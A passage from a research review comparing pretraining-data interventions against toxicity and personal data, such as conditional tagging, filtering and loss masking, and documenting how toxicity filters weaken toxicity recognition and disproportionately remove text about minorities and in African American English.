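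Conditional training and filtering were generally the most robust. On toxicity and personal data, the average score of the conditionally trained model's responses stayed up to ten times lower than the plain model's. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity and the least robust on personal data. Its success on toxicity makes sense because it is the only one of the five that trains the model against particular continuations. For every method, the average response got worse with each round, with no clear plateau after ten rounds.

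Tagging looks worse when judged by the single most effective prompts than by the averages. On toxicity, the best prompt against the plain model drew responses with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the tagged model (conditional training) and 0.008 for unlikelihood. But on personal data, the best prompt drew 0.058 items per character from the tagged model and only 0.036 from the plain one. That prompt was a list of email addresses, and 0.058 is about one item every 17 characters, as expected if the model simply continued the list. The prompt influenced the model more than the tag did, which is a clear case of leakage.

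The position of the tag may have contributed. Korbak and colleagues put the "good" tag before the adversarial prompt, and in the toxicity task the prompts were unfinished sentences, so the tag came before a sentence that had already begun badly. In training, such a sentence would nearly always have been tagged "bad". Tagging sentence by sentence could therefore teach the model to follow an abusive sentence with a civil one, but not to finish an abusive sentence politely.

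### Feedback from the start, or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues compared using feedback from the start of pretraining with the usual practice of correcting a model afterwards. They took plain models that were 50% or 90% of the way through pretraining and trained them with each of the five methods on the remaining tokens (1.66 billion and roughly 300 million, respectively).

None of these models matched conditional training from the start. On personal data, conditional training throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when the feedback covered the second half and, apparently, 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. (The paper attributes the last figure to "3.3B tokens", presumably a slip for 330 million.) The model trained with tags throughout took ten rounds of adversarial prompts to behave as badly as a model with late tags did after one. Korbak and colleagues conclude that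 it is better never to learn the bad behavior than to learn it and try to unlearn it. They also cite evidence that larger models are more resistant to forgetting their training data, so the advantage might grow with size.

There are reasons to discount the size of the gap. Conditional training needs two new symbols in the model's vocabulary, and adding them to a trained model made its output and its ability noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens, about a third of the shorter run. Late feedback also used the same general text as pretraining, whereas developers usually fine-tune on small, carefully chosen datasets. And the comparison leaves out reinforcement learning, which Korbak and colleagues tried but dropped because their results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. The experiment shows that more feedback of the same kind works better than less, but not that tagged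 pretraining beats the post-training that companies use.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested when to introduce a package of safety measures, using models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens. The package included rewriting harmful text, adding refusals and inserting warning tags. It began at the start of pretraining for one model, after 20% for another and after 60% for a third, and the later two trained only on safe text until then. To test filtering alone, they trained a fourth model only on safe text throughout.

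With ordinary sampling, the base models that got the package after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest, and the filtered model was the least safe. Starting at the beginning was best only when the generation procedure used the warning tags to drop continuations likely to lead to one. The best time to start therefore depends on whether the deployed system uses the tags. These results don't directly contradict Korbak and colleagues, because none of the models first learned from uncleaned text and then had to unlearn it.

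### Whole documents against single sentences

Conditional training beat filtering on two of the three goals, but filtering worked on whole documents, while conditional training tagged sentences or lines.

On toxicity, the filter removed a document if its sentences had an average score above 0.00078, while conditional training tagged a sentence "bad" if its own score was above 0.00056. If a document has 19 sentences that score 0.0003 and one that scores 0.02, a 2% chance of toxicity according to the classifier, the average is 0.0013 and the filter deletes all 20 sentences. Conditional training tags one sentence as bad and learns from the other 19 as good examples. If every sentence instead scores 0.0007, the filter keeps the document and the model trains on it as good text, whereas conditional training tags all 20 sentences as bad. Conditional training does better in the first case because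 it judges each sentence separately, and in the second because its threshold is stricter. Neither advantage comes from keeping the bad text.

A filter's effectiveness can depend heavily on the unit of text it removes. In Rathi and Radford's experiments on medical text, filtering single tokens spared other abilities and removed more of the target knowledge than filtering documents did. With 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the document-filtered model did, and 1/7,000 to match the token-filtered one. A filter that worked sentence by sentence would probably have closed some of the gap, though medical knowledge is a different target from toxicity, and Korbak and colleagues' finding that tags work much better on sentences than on documents may not hold for filters.

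Such a filter is easy to build with loss masking, which lets the model read a bad sentence without training it to produce one. Wang and colleagues tried this on their Reddit documents, and the model predicted harmless Reddit text about as well as one that had never seen the toxic sentences. They did not train a tagged model for comparison, so a direct test of loss masking against tagging, with the same classifier, threshold and sentences, is still missing.

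The filter's threshold was looser for the other two goals as well. For personal data, a sentence was "good" only if it contained no detected items, while the filter accepted documents with up to about one item per 3,500 characters. For code, a line was "good" only if it had no violations, while the filter allowed about one per 420 characters. Korbak and colleagues had tried several thresholds for each method and kept the ones with the best combination of clean output and low divergence. The looser filters were therefore probably a compromise, since a stricter filter would have left less text. Tagging has the advantage that it can use a strict standard without discarding text, which Prabhumoye and colleagues also found when they ran short of clean replacement text. Filtering's better result on PEP8 is more impressive given its looser standard.

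The filtered models' higher divergence from GPT-3 seems more likely to come from losing subjects and styles along with the deleted documents than from repeating the filtered data, since a few passes over the same text do little harm.

The tagged models' results also depend on how Korbak and colleagues supplied the tag. For toxicity and personal data, they gave the model one "good" tag at the start and then blocked it from generating either tag. Every later sentence in a sample was therefore untagged, although only 1% of the training sentences had been. The model evidently kept following the first tag for samples of up to 128 tokens, but it is unclear whether it would do so over several pages. For code, they let the model write a new "good" tag before each line and removed the tags afterwards.

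### Evidence from larger models

A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no repeat of the five-way comparison with larger models. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), presents the same experiments and adds a theoretical frame. It treats the plain model as a prior, a first estimate of what text looks like, which conditional training updates on the evidence that the text satisfies human preferences. The thesis argues that the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point, performs the same kind of update by a different method.

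Two larger studies from 2026 test parts of the original result. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used tags to improve ability instead of reducing harm. A separate language model rated documents on writing, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, and each got one of five labels from "low" to "high". The researchers pretrained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 106 billion tokens, labeling only the math and code documents. It averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for plain training, and scored 37.7 on HumanEval, compared with 32.8. Tags had not helped Korbak and colleagues' models on HumanEval, possibly because those tags were based on PEP8, which covers the layout of code and not whether it works.

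The gain depended on supplying a label at test time. In a related experiment that continued training an existing model, performance without a label stayed close to that of plain training. Cui and colleagues also got good results with one label per document, so sentence tags may be better only for faults, such as insults, that occupy a small part of a text.

Castillo and colleagues feed tags into the model separately from the text. They came closest to a controlled test of that design at about 400 million parameters, where they also trained an ordinary model on the same data with the same recipe. They steered each model toward 50 concepts, had another model rate how strongly each concept appeared from 0 to 2, and then searched for prompts that would remove the concept. After these attacks, their model still scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while the ordinary model scored at most 0.83 with any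 steering method.

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning removed 2 of 37 concepts from their 3-billion-parameter model, but 21 of 47 from a similar-sized model steered by instructions in the prompt. This supports the suspicion that tags in the text are weak because they share a channel with the user's words. The protection doesn't extend to attacks that alter the model's internal activations, which weakened the steering about as much as they weakened other methods. The labeling also takes a lot of computing power. Castillo and colleagues kept it to between 5% and 10% of their computing budget by repeating the data nearly ten times, and estimate that labeling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much computing power as pretraining. Korbak and colleagues expect labeling with two simple tags to take little computing power, because the classifier can be much smaller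 than the model it helps to train.

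## Toxicity filters and the ability to recognize toxicity

Language models often have to recognize toxic text as well as avoid writing it. Online platforms use them to moderate posts, and a chatbot has to recognize that a message is abusive before it can respond sensibly. Removing insults from the training data may weaken this ability. Prabhumoye and colleagues saw no such loss when they replaced the toxic 4% of their samples with clean ones, though this filter was mild.

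Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested much heavier filters. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources, quality or toxicity of the training data.

### Filtering at five thresholds

Longpre and colleagues used two public corpora, C4 (a cleaned collection of web pages from 2019) and the Pile, which Korbak and colleagues had also used. They scored each document with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold, testing thresholds of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Perspective's documentation recommends thresholds between 0.3 and 0.9, so the strictest filter used the lowest recommended threshold. They also tried a word-list filter, which removes every document containing a listed obscene word. They tried an inverse filter only on C4, removing the least toxic documents (those scoring below 0.06).

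To measure toxicity identification, Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately on three datasets, each time testing it on new examples from the same dataset. Social Bias Frames covers offensive posts and the stereotypes they imply. Toxigen covers subtle toxicity toward minority groups. DynaHate contains hate speech that people wrote over four rounds to fool a classifier, and they tested on the last two rounds. They measured the area under the curve, which is how often a model rates a randomly chosen toxic text as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one.

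The tests of toxic generation used models without fine-tuning. Two measured Gehman and colleagues' toxicity probability, one for toxic prompts and one for harmless prompts. A third used prompts about gender, race and religion.

They summarized each set of tests as the average percentage change from the unfiltered model:

$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{m_k^{\text{filtered}} - m_k^{\text{full}}}{m_k^{\text{full}}}$$

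Here m_k is the result on test k, and K is 4 for identification and 3 for generation. A good filter would have a strongly negative generation score and an identification score near zero. These are the results for C4:

| Filter on C4 | Data kept | Social Bias Frames | Toxigen | DynaHate round 3 | DynaHate round 4 | Identification score | Generation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 92.2% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
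| None | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 97.7% | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| 0.9 | 94.9% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| 0.7 | 85.8% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| 0.5 | 75.8% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| 0.3 | 60.8% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Word list | 78.6% | 89.8 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.8 | −1.8 | −25.6 |

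Filtering at thresholds down to 0.5 only slightly reduced the ability to recognize toxicity. Removing a quarter of C4 reduced toxic generation by about a third and toxicity identification by less than 2%. The word list removed almost as much text and reduced identification by the same amount, but it reduced toxic generation by only a quarter.

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 removed another 15% of the corpus and nearly tripled the loss in the model's ability to identify toxicity. Most of the loss was on DynaHate. Compared with the unfiltered model, scores fell by 2.0% on Social Bias Frames, 1.0% on Toxigen, 7.8% on DynaHate's third round and 10.2% on its fourth. In the fourth round, the unfiltered model ranked a harmless post as more toxic than a hateful one 15.8% of the time, while the filtered model did so 24.4% of the time.

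It is unclear why performance fell so much more on DynaHate than on Toxigen, since Longpre and colleagues describe both as adversarial. Perhaps the repeated search for posts that the classifier misjudged left DynaHate with fewer telltale words for a model to pick up in fine-tuning. The model would then depend more on what it had learned about abuse in pretraining.

Fine-tuning did not make up for the text the filters removed, even though each model processed 1.28 million labeled examples per dataset, counting repeats. Even with the strictest filter, at a threshold of 0.3, the model produced at least one toxic continuation for 55% of the toxic prompts, compared with 84.6% without a filter.

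### Missing insults and missing data

The strictest filter removed 39% of C4, so the model trained on the rest might have become worse at recognizing toxicity simply because it had less data. According to the listed settings, every model of this size trained for the same number of steps, about 185 billion tokens. The filtered models apparently had as much training as the others, but on fewer distinct documents.

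The experiments with quality filters show that a smaller corpus is not enough to cause the loss in toxicity identification. Longpre and colleagues filtered for quality with the classifier Google had used for PaLM, which rates how closely a document resembles sources such as Wikipedia and books. Their strictest quality filter kept only 45.6% of C4, less than any toxicity filter, yet toxicity identification improved by 1.8%.

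Removing whole sources from the Pile gave a similar result. Leaving out books, 7% of the data, lowered toxicity identification by 1.3%, while leaving out code and math, 19% of the data, raised it by 0.2%. Books were the most toxic source in the Pile, since novels contain strong language and sex scenes. The ability to recognize toxicity therefore depends more on the kind of text removed than on the amount.

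The effect on other abilities is harder to interpret. Longpre and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to answer questions and tested them on datasets from several fields, most of them unrelated to toxicity. The toxicity filter at 0.3 lowered the average result by 2.7%, with the largest drop, 4.4%, on questions drawn from the web. They caution that the results may have fallen because the filtered models had less training data overall.

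The quality filter gives some reason to doubt that explanation. At its strictest setting it removed more of C4 than the toxicity filter did, and question answering improved by 0.7% on average. But the two filters remove very different text. The quality filter removes pages that resemble neither an encyclopedia nor a book, which may have taught the model little. Toxic documents in C4 were on average 2.5 times as long as the rest and scored higher for quality, so a toxicity filter discards a good deal of useful prose. A model trained on a random 61% of C4 would help separate the effect of less data from the effect of losing this particular text, but the study doesn't include one.

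The overlap between toxicity and quality is also a problem for developers who filter only for quality. The four quality filters raised toxic generation by 7% to 11%, perhaps because a corpus with less low-quality text contains a larger share of toxic but well-written text. That cannot be the full explanation, because removing the highest-quality documents instead also raised toxic generation, by 9.7%. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single quality score is too crude to predict these effects.

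### The Pile and the size of the loss

Longpre and colleagues could train each model only once, so some of the differences between models are due to chance. For unfiltered C4, they reported a Social Bias Frames score of 91.2 alongside the toxicity filter results and 93.1 alongside the quality filter results. This 1.9-point gap is larger than the effect of any toxicity filter on that dataset except the inverse filter, which raised the score by 2.0 points.

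The averages are more stable than the single results. Compared with the second set of unfiltered results, the filter at 0.3 lowers identification by 5.1% instead of 5.2%, and the inverse filter raises it by 1.5% instead of 1.4%. The Pile shows the same pattern, with identification scores of −0.5, −0.9, −1.0, −1.6 and −2.7 as the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.3, so it is fairly safe to conclude that stricter toxicity filters weaken recognition.

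The sharp drop at 0.3 is less certain. On the Pile, that threshold kept 60.1% of the data, almost the same share as on C4, but the result on DynaHate's fourth round fell only from 84.1 to 81.3. Toxic generation also fell less, by 31% compared with 52% on C4. The filter may have left more abuse in the Pile, because its documents are on average 2.4 times as long as those in C4, and a long document such as a novel can contain many insults and still get a low overall score. If so, the Pile models lost less of their ability to recognize toxicity because more toxic examples remained in their training data. But the 10% loss on C4 could also be partly due to an unlucky training run.

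A threshold that works for one corpus may be unsuitable for another. Filtering at a Perspective score of 0.5 removed 24% of C4 and 19% of the Pile, but only 4% of Prabhumoye and colleagues' corpus. To predict how much filtering will weaken a model's ability to recognize toxicity, a developer should look at the share and kind of text the threshold removes.

### Choosing recognition over clean output

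The inverse filter gave the best result on all four identification tests, though it raised the share of text with a score above 0.5 only from about 24% to 26%. Longpre and colleagues recommend such filters to developers who need a model to recognize toxicity. They also suggest that pretraining should generally prioritize recognizing toxicity over avoiding toxic output, because developers can reduce toxic output later, for example by fine-tuning the model to follow instructions.

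This advice is sensible for a model used only for moderation, since nobody reads the text it might generate. The tradeoff looks worse for a general-purpose model. The inverse filter improved toxicity identification by 1.4% but raised toxic generation by 15.6%, so its value depends on how well later correction works, which Longpre and colleagues did not test. In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, late feedback worked less well than feedback from the start.

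Tagging might avoid the choice. Longpre and colleagues showed a drawback of filtering, but they trained no tagged models for comparison. The closest comparison comes from Prabhumoye and colleagues, whose largest tagged and filtered models recognized bias about equally well. However, their filter was far milder than the ones that did the most damage to C4.

### Why Meta left Llama 2's data mostly unfiltered

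Meta made a similar argument for its own model the same year. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company left out certain websites known to hold a lot of personal information about private individuals and did no further filtering. It gave three reasons:

- **Wider use:** a model trained on unfiltered text can do more tasks, and Meta's example was classifying hate speech.
- **Demographic erasure:** heavy filtering can accidentally remove text about some groups of people. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) cites evidence that C4's filtering went along with fewer mentions of groups vulnerable to discrimination.
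- **Easier safety training:** the chat version, Llama 2-Chat, could learn safe behavior from fewer examples.

Longpre and colleagues' results support the first reason, but only for strict filters. Meta's choice was also common at the time. Longpre and colleagues list the filters used for 17 well-known models. All 17 had some kind of quality filter, but only T5, LaMDA, Chinchilla and BLOOM had one for toxicity.

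The third reason has weaker support. Meta says it observed that models trained on less filtered data needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe, but gives no figures. It also cites three papers, but the results on late feedback in one of them, by Korbak and colleagues, suggest the opposite.

Meta estimated that only about 0.2% of the English documents in its corpus were toxic, which would leave a filter little to remove. It made the estimate with HateBERT, which *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) describes as a version of the older language model BERT retrained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abusive content. Meta fine-tuned HateBERT on Toxigen, used it to score every line of a document, and counted the document as toxic if the average score was 0.5 or more. A page with one line scored 1 and 19 lines scored 0 averages 0.05, so it counts as clean. The estimate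 therefore probably misses most documents in which only a small part of the text is abusive.

The untuned Llama 2 models were no less toxic than their competitors. When Meta tested them with prompts from Toxigen, 21% to 26% of their output was toxic, depending on model size, compared with 15% to 23% for Falcon, another open model. Meta speculated that its own light filtering might be the reason and warned developers not to deploy the models without significant safety tuning.

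Other developers now filter more. Rathi and Radford write that most leading AI companies use at least basic data filtering for safety, citing the paper on Meta's next model, Llama 3, as one example. Beam's developers combined filtering with safety post-training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, they trained one copy of the model for safety and another for general ability, then taught the final model to imitate both.

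### Larger models and models after post-training

Nobody appears to have repeated Longpre and colleagues' experiment on models much larger than 1.5 billion parameters, but newer studies each test part of the question. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of a similar size and found that toxicity detection improved steadily as they added 4chan posts to clean training data.

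Post-training can also improve recognition. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) found that models fine-tuned to follow instructions were consistently better than their base versions at telling toxic sentences from harmless ones. The comparison did not include models trained on filtered data, so it can't show whether post-training restores the recognition ability lost to filtering. It also used Toxigen, the dataset on which Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter did the least harm.

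Rathi and Radford measured recognition after filtering, but of medical text rather than toxic text. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to tell medical tokens from other tokens. The classifiers did slightly worse on models trained on filtered data than on models trained on unfiltered data, and the gap shrank as the models grew to 1.8 billion parameters.

They also taught their largest models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. The result depended on how they filtered the pretraining data. A model pretrained with each medical token replaced by a placeholder refused held-out health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. A model pretrained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Longpre and colleagues also removed whole documents,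 so their filters are closer to the second method.

There is good reason not to apply the encouraging part of this result to toxicity. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model recognizes medical text because the words are unfamiliar. The filtered models struggled to make the finer distinction between texts on neurology and texts on infectious disease, since both subjects were unfamiliar. Toxic text consists largely of words that the model has often seen in harmless sentences. DynaHate may therefore pose a similar problem, because telling a hateful post from a harmless one takes more than noticing unusual words.

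Safety training does not always make up for what a filter removed. *Deep Ignorance* cites two 2025 studies in which researchers filtered toxic and other harmful text out of the pretraining data and later fine-tuned the models for safety. Some of these models were easier to attack with certain kinds of prompts than models pretrained on unfiltered data and given the same safety training.

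## The C4 word list and what filters remove by mistake

Filters also remove harmless text, and they remove more of it from some groups of people than from others. The best-documented case is C4, one of the two corpora in Longpre and colleagues' experiments. Its creators built it from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Among other cleaning steps, they discarded every page containing any word from a public list, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the list originally kept offensive words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It contains slurs, but also words such as "sex". A false match removes a whole page from C4, where in autocomplete it would have removed only one suggestion.

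Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus with and without the word list. The list reduced C4 from 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens to 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens, removing 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

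### Whose text the list removed

Dodge and colleagues then searched for 22 kinds of identity words, relating to gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each, they computed the pointwise mutual information between mentioning the word and being removed:

$$\text{PMI} = \log \frac{P(\text{mention and removal})}{P(\text{mention})\,P(\text{removal})}$$

The value is zero if the two are unrelated and rises as they coincide more often than chance would predict. Words for sexual orientations, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the strongest association with removal, ahead of words for race and ethnicity. The researchers read a random sample of 50 documents. Most were the kind the list was meant to catch, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or not sexual, including several about same-sex marriage or dating.

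The list also removed pages in some dialects far more often than in others. Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data to estimate the most likely dialect of each page. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. In the finished corpus, only 0.07% of the pages are in African American English.

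That last figure is low mainly because African American English was already very rare in the crawl, or at least because the dialect model, which learned from tweets, rarely recognized it on web pages. Restoring the 42% that the word list removed would bring the dialect to only about 0.11% of the pages.

### How much worse the models became

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) measured how removing toxicity affects a model rather than a corpus. They applied four methods to a version of GPT-2. One was further training on non-toxic comments, and the others used a toxicity classifier or a second language model to influence or select the output. They then compared the model's perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and on equivalents in African American English, which separated the effect of dialect from that of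 subject.

Perplexity rose on all the harmless text, but it rose most on text by or about minorities. With PPLM, a method that adjusts the model's activations during generation, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Stronger settings widened the gap. Before any intervention, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. Under the strongest setting of another method, GeDi, that ratio rose to almost 400. The ratio is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its practical size, because strong GeDi settings make perplexity enormous on any text.

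Crowdworkers saw the same pattern in the models' output. Xu and colleagues gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and asked the workers to compare the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. After prompts in African American English, the detoxified models' continuations were less fluent, matched the style less well and tended to change the subject.

None of these four methods filters the pretraining data, but *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) also tested pretraining filters, using 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on C4. The researchers removed documents with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. In the table, loss is the average negative log-probability per token, so lower is better. LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts a passage's last word.

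| Filter on C4 | Documents kept | Loss on text scoring below 0.1 | Loss on text scoring 0.5 or more | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 50.1% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 34.9% |
| None, model with 417 million parameters | 100% | 2.55 | 2.91 | 41.9% |

The strictest filter multiplied perplexity on the most toxic text by about 2.5, which is roughly what a filter should do. It also raised perplexity on the cleanest text by 19%, and the filtered model did worse on LAMBADA than an unfiltered model less than a third its size.

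The two studies started from different versions of C4, so these thresholds can't be compared directly with Longpre and colleagues', though they look far stricter. Longpre and colleagues' filter at 0.5 removed 24% of their documents, but only 0.6% of the documents in Welbl and colleagues' copy scored 0.5 or more, probably because that copy had already been filtered with the word list.

Welbl and colleagues compared losses on Wikipedia sentences about different groups. The unfiltered model had nearly the same loss on sentences about actresses and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but the model trained on filtered data did worse on those about actresses. Among the ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss without filtering, but filtering raised its loss the most. Tweets in African American English already had a higher loss than White-aligned tweets (5.53 against 4.77), and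 filtering widened the gap.

Even a small gap in loss doesn't prove that a group is unaffected. Welbl and colleagues show this for filters that screen a model's output. If every text has at least a probability ε of getting past the filter, the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by no more than

$$-\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

Suppose an output filter blocks 99% of texts about women. The model would then hardly ever mention a woman, but its loss on texts of 100 tokens would rise by at most 0.046, which is barely noticeable in a table of average losses.

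### Perspective scores against human raters

The bias probably comes from the classifiers, which learn it from their training data. Xu and colleagues explain that people who label comments often misread African American English as toxic, and that many truly toxic comments are about minorities, so a classifier learns to associate the dialect and identity words with toxicity. In Welbl and colleagues' sample, Perspective scored 27.9% of tweets in African American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of White-aligned tweets.

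The same classifier often scores the finished model too, which makes its errors hard to notice. Welbl and colleagues therefore had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per model. On average, the raters agreed that the methods made the models less toxic. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, the raters found far fewer toxic ones than expected from the scores, and the disagreement grew with the strength of the intervention. After strong detoxification, most of the output that Perspective scored as likely to be toxic was harmless.

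The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the flagged continuations from the unfiltered model and in 30.2% of those from the strictly filtered model. One of the researchers checked 50 continuations and judged a third toxic, a third harmless and a third unclear.

Perspective's scores and human ratings also differed on dialect. According to Perspective, the filtered model was still more likely to give a toxic response to prompts in African American English (0.22) than to prompts in White-aligned English (0.14). Human raters gave the responses average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 samples per dialect.

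We would expect this pattern from any imperfect classifier, because cleaner text contains less toxic material to find while the classifier's error rates stay the same. The classifier in the 1,000-document example flags 80% of toxic documents and 2.1% of harmless ones. When 50 documents are toxic, it flags 40 of them and 20 harmless ones, so two thirds of the documents it flags are toxic. When only 2 are toxic, it flags about 1.6 of them and 21 harmless ones, so 93% of the documents it flags are harmless.

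### Newer classifiers

Several developers now use trained classifiers instead of word lists, but when harmful text is rare, much of what a classifier flags can still be harmless. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* scored about 500 million documents with the SafeLM classifier, which rates text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Documents rated 3 or higher made up 27.6 billion tokens, 5.5% of the corpus. If the classifier wrongly rated 2% of the harmless text 3 or higher, more than a third of the text the paper's filter excluded would be harmless.

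*What Are They Filtering Out?* compared seven filters on samples of Common Crawl from August 2024. It identified people in the text who had Wikipedia pages, grouped them by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin, and measured how much of the text about each group the filters removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
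| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, used for the Pile | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter, similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter, similarity to WebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The three toxicity classifiers removed much less than the C4 word list, and Perspective affected the four groups almost equally. The other two removed text about Western women about three or four times as often as text about Western men. The study's conclusion that filtering affects women most holds mainly for the filters aimed at harmful language. The quality filters removed far more text and affected men more. The study covers only people famous enough for Wikipedia, so it provides little evidence of how the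 filters affect ordinary people's own writing.

Old books and newspapers cause different false alarms. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) worked with Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain text mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. The existing toxicity classifier they tried gave higher scores to text with many capital letters and reacted to words such as "fear" and "army". A word list would have done no better, since "bitch" in one set of newspapers always meant a female dog or another animal. They trained a new classifier, Celadon, on a language model's ratings of five kinds of harm from 0 to 3. That language model was very sensitive to any description of violence, so Celadon may have learned some of that sensitivity.

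Arnett and colleagues propose keeping mildly toxic texts with a content warning and rewriting the most toxic texts. A false alarm then does less harm, because a harmless newspaper column that scores 1 stays in the corpus.

Quality filters can also discard valuable text by mistake. In *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection, the company that developed Beam, found that standard rules for cleaning web text would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in its selected web pages on math, code and science. Those tokens, about 1.8 trillion, make up 13% of the unique text in its pretraining data. Instead, Reflection sorted pages by subject and wrote separate rules for each. It also tested quality classifiers on a small set of deliberately difficult documents, including well-written ones about taboo subjects. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used classifier, scored 0.52 on area under the curve, barely better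 than guessing, while Beam's own classifier scored 0.91.

Beam's developers also found that their filter for blank scanned pages discards a good page 0.06% of the time. Their description of safety filtering, which removes sexual content and personal information, includes no such figure. *What Are They Filtering Out?*, which surveyed 55 technical reports, found that recent developers tend to describe their filters only in general terms, so outsiders can rarely check whose text the filters remove.

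### The same mistake under filtering and tagging

When a harmless text is flagged by mistake, filtering deletes it. Tagging keeps the text, so the model still learns from it, but the model also learns to associate similar text with the "bad" tag.

Suppose a dialect makes up 2% of a corpus, and a classifier flags documents at the rates of the C4 word list: 42% in the dialect and 6.2% in the rest. If the flagged documents are removed, the dialect makes up 1.2% of what remains. If they are tagged "bad" instead, the dialect makes up 12% of the documents tagged "bad" and 1.2% of those tagged "good". If both models fit their data perfectly, the tagged model asked for "good" will use the dialect as rarely as the filtered model does, so keeping the documents doesn't restore the dialect to the output that users see.

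The tagged model was trained on all of the dialect documents, while the filtered model was trained without 42% of them. The tagged model should therefore still be better at understanding a user who writes in the dialect, provided that what it learned under "bad" carries over to "good".

However, the filtered model has no tag that links the dialect to insults. In the tagged model, a prompt in the dialect raises the probability of the "bad" tag from about 7% to 42%. A perfect model would follow that tag with mostly harmless dialect text, because most dialect text with the tag was flagged by mistake. A real model may generalize too far and treat the dialect as a cue for the insults that share the tag. Blocking the "bad" tag at generation time, as Korbak and colleagues did, stops the model from writing the tag but does not remove any association it has learned.

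Misses put toxic text into the good mode under both methods, as with the 10 missed documents in the 1,000-document example.

Frequent false alarms also make the bad tag less informative. If only 2 of the 1,000 documents are toxic, 93% of the documents tagged "bad" are harmless. The model would mostly learn to associate the tag with whatever harmless features triggered the classifier.

This comparison is an inference from how the two methods work. Xu and colleagues expected models with control codes, such as CTRL, to show the same biases as the models they tested, but they did not train or test any with control codes. A direct test would train one model on filtered data and another on tagged data, using the same classifier and threshold for both, then give the tagged model the "good" tag and compare the two models' losses on harmless text in each dialect.

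Tagging lets a developer keep a doubtful document but leave it unlabeled, whereas a filter must either keep or delete it. Prabhumoye and colleagues did this with samples that scored between their two thresholds. Many false alarms probably fall in that middle range, where the model could learn from them without learning that they are bad. A harmless sentence that gets a high score, such as one containing the word "gay", would still get the wrong tag.

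## Adding 4chan posts to the training data

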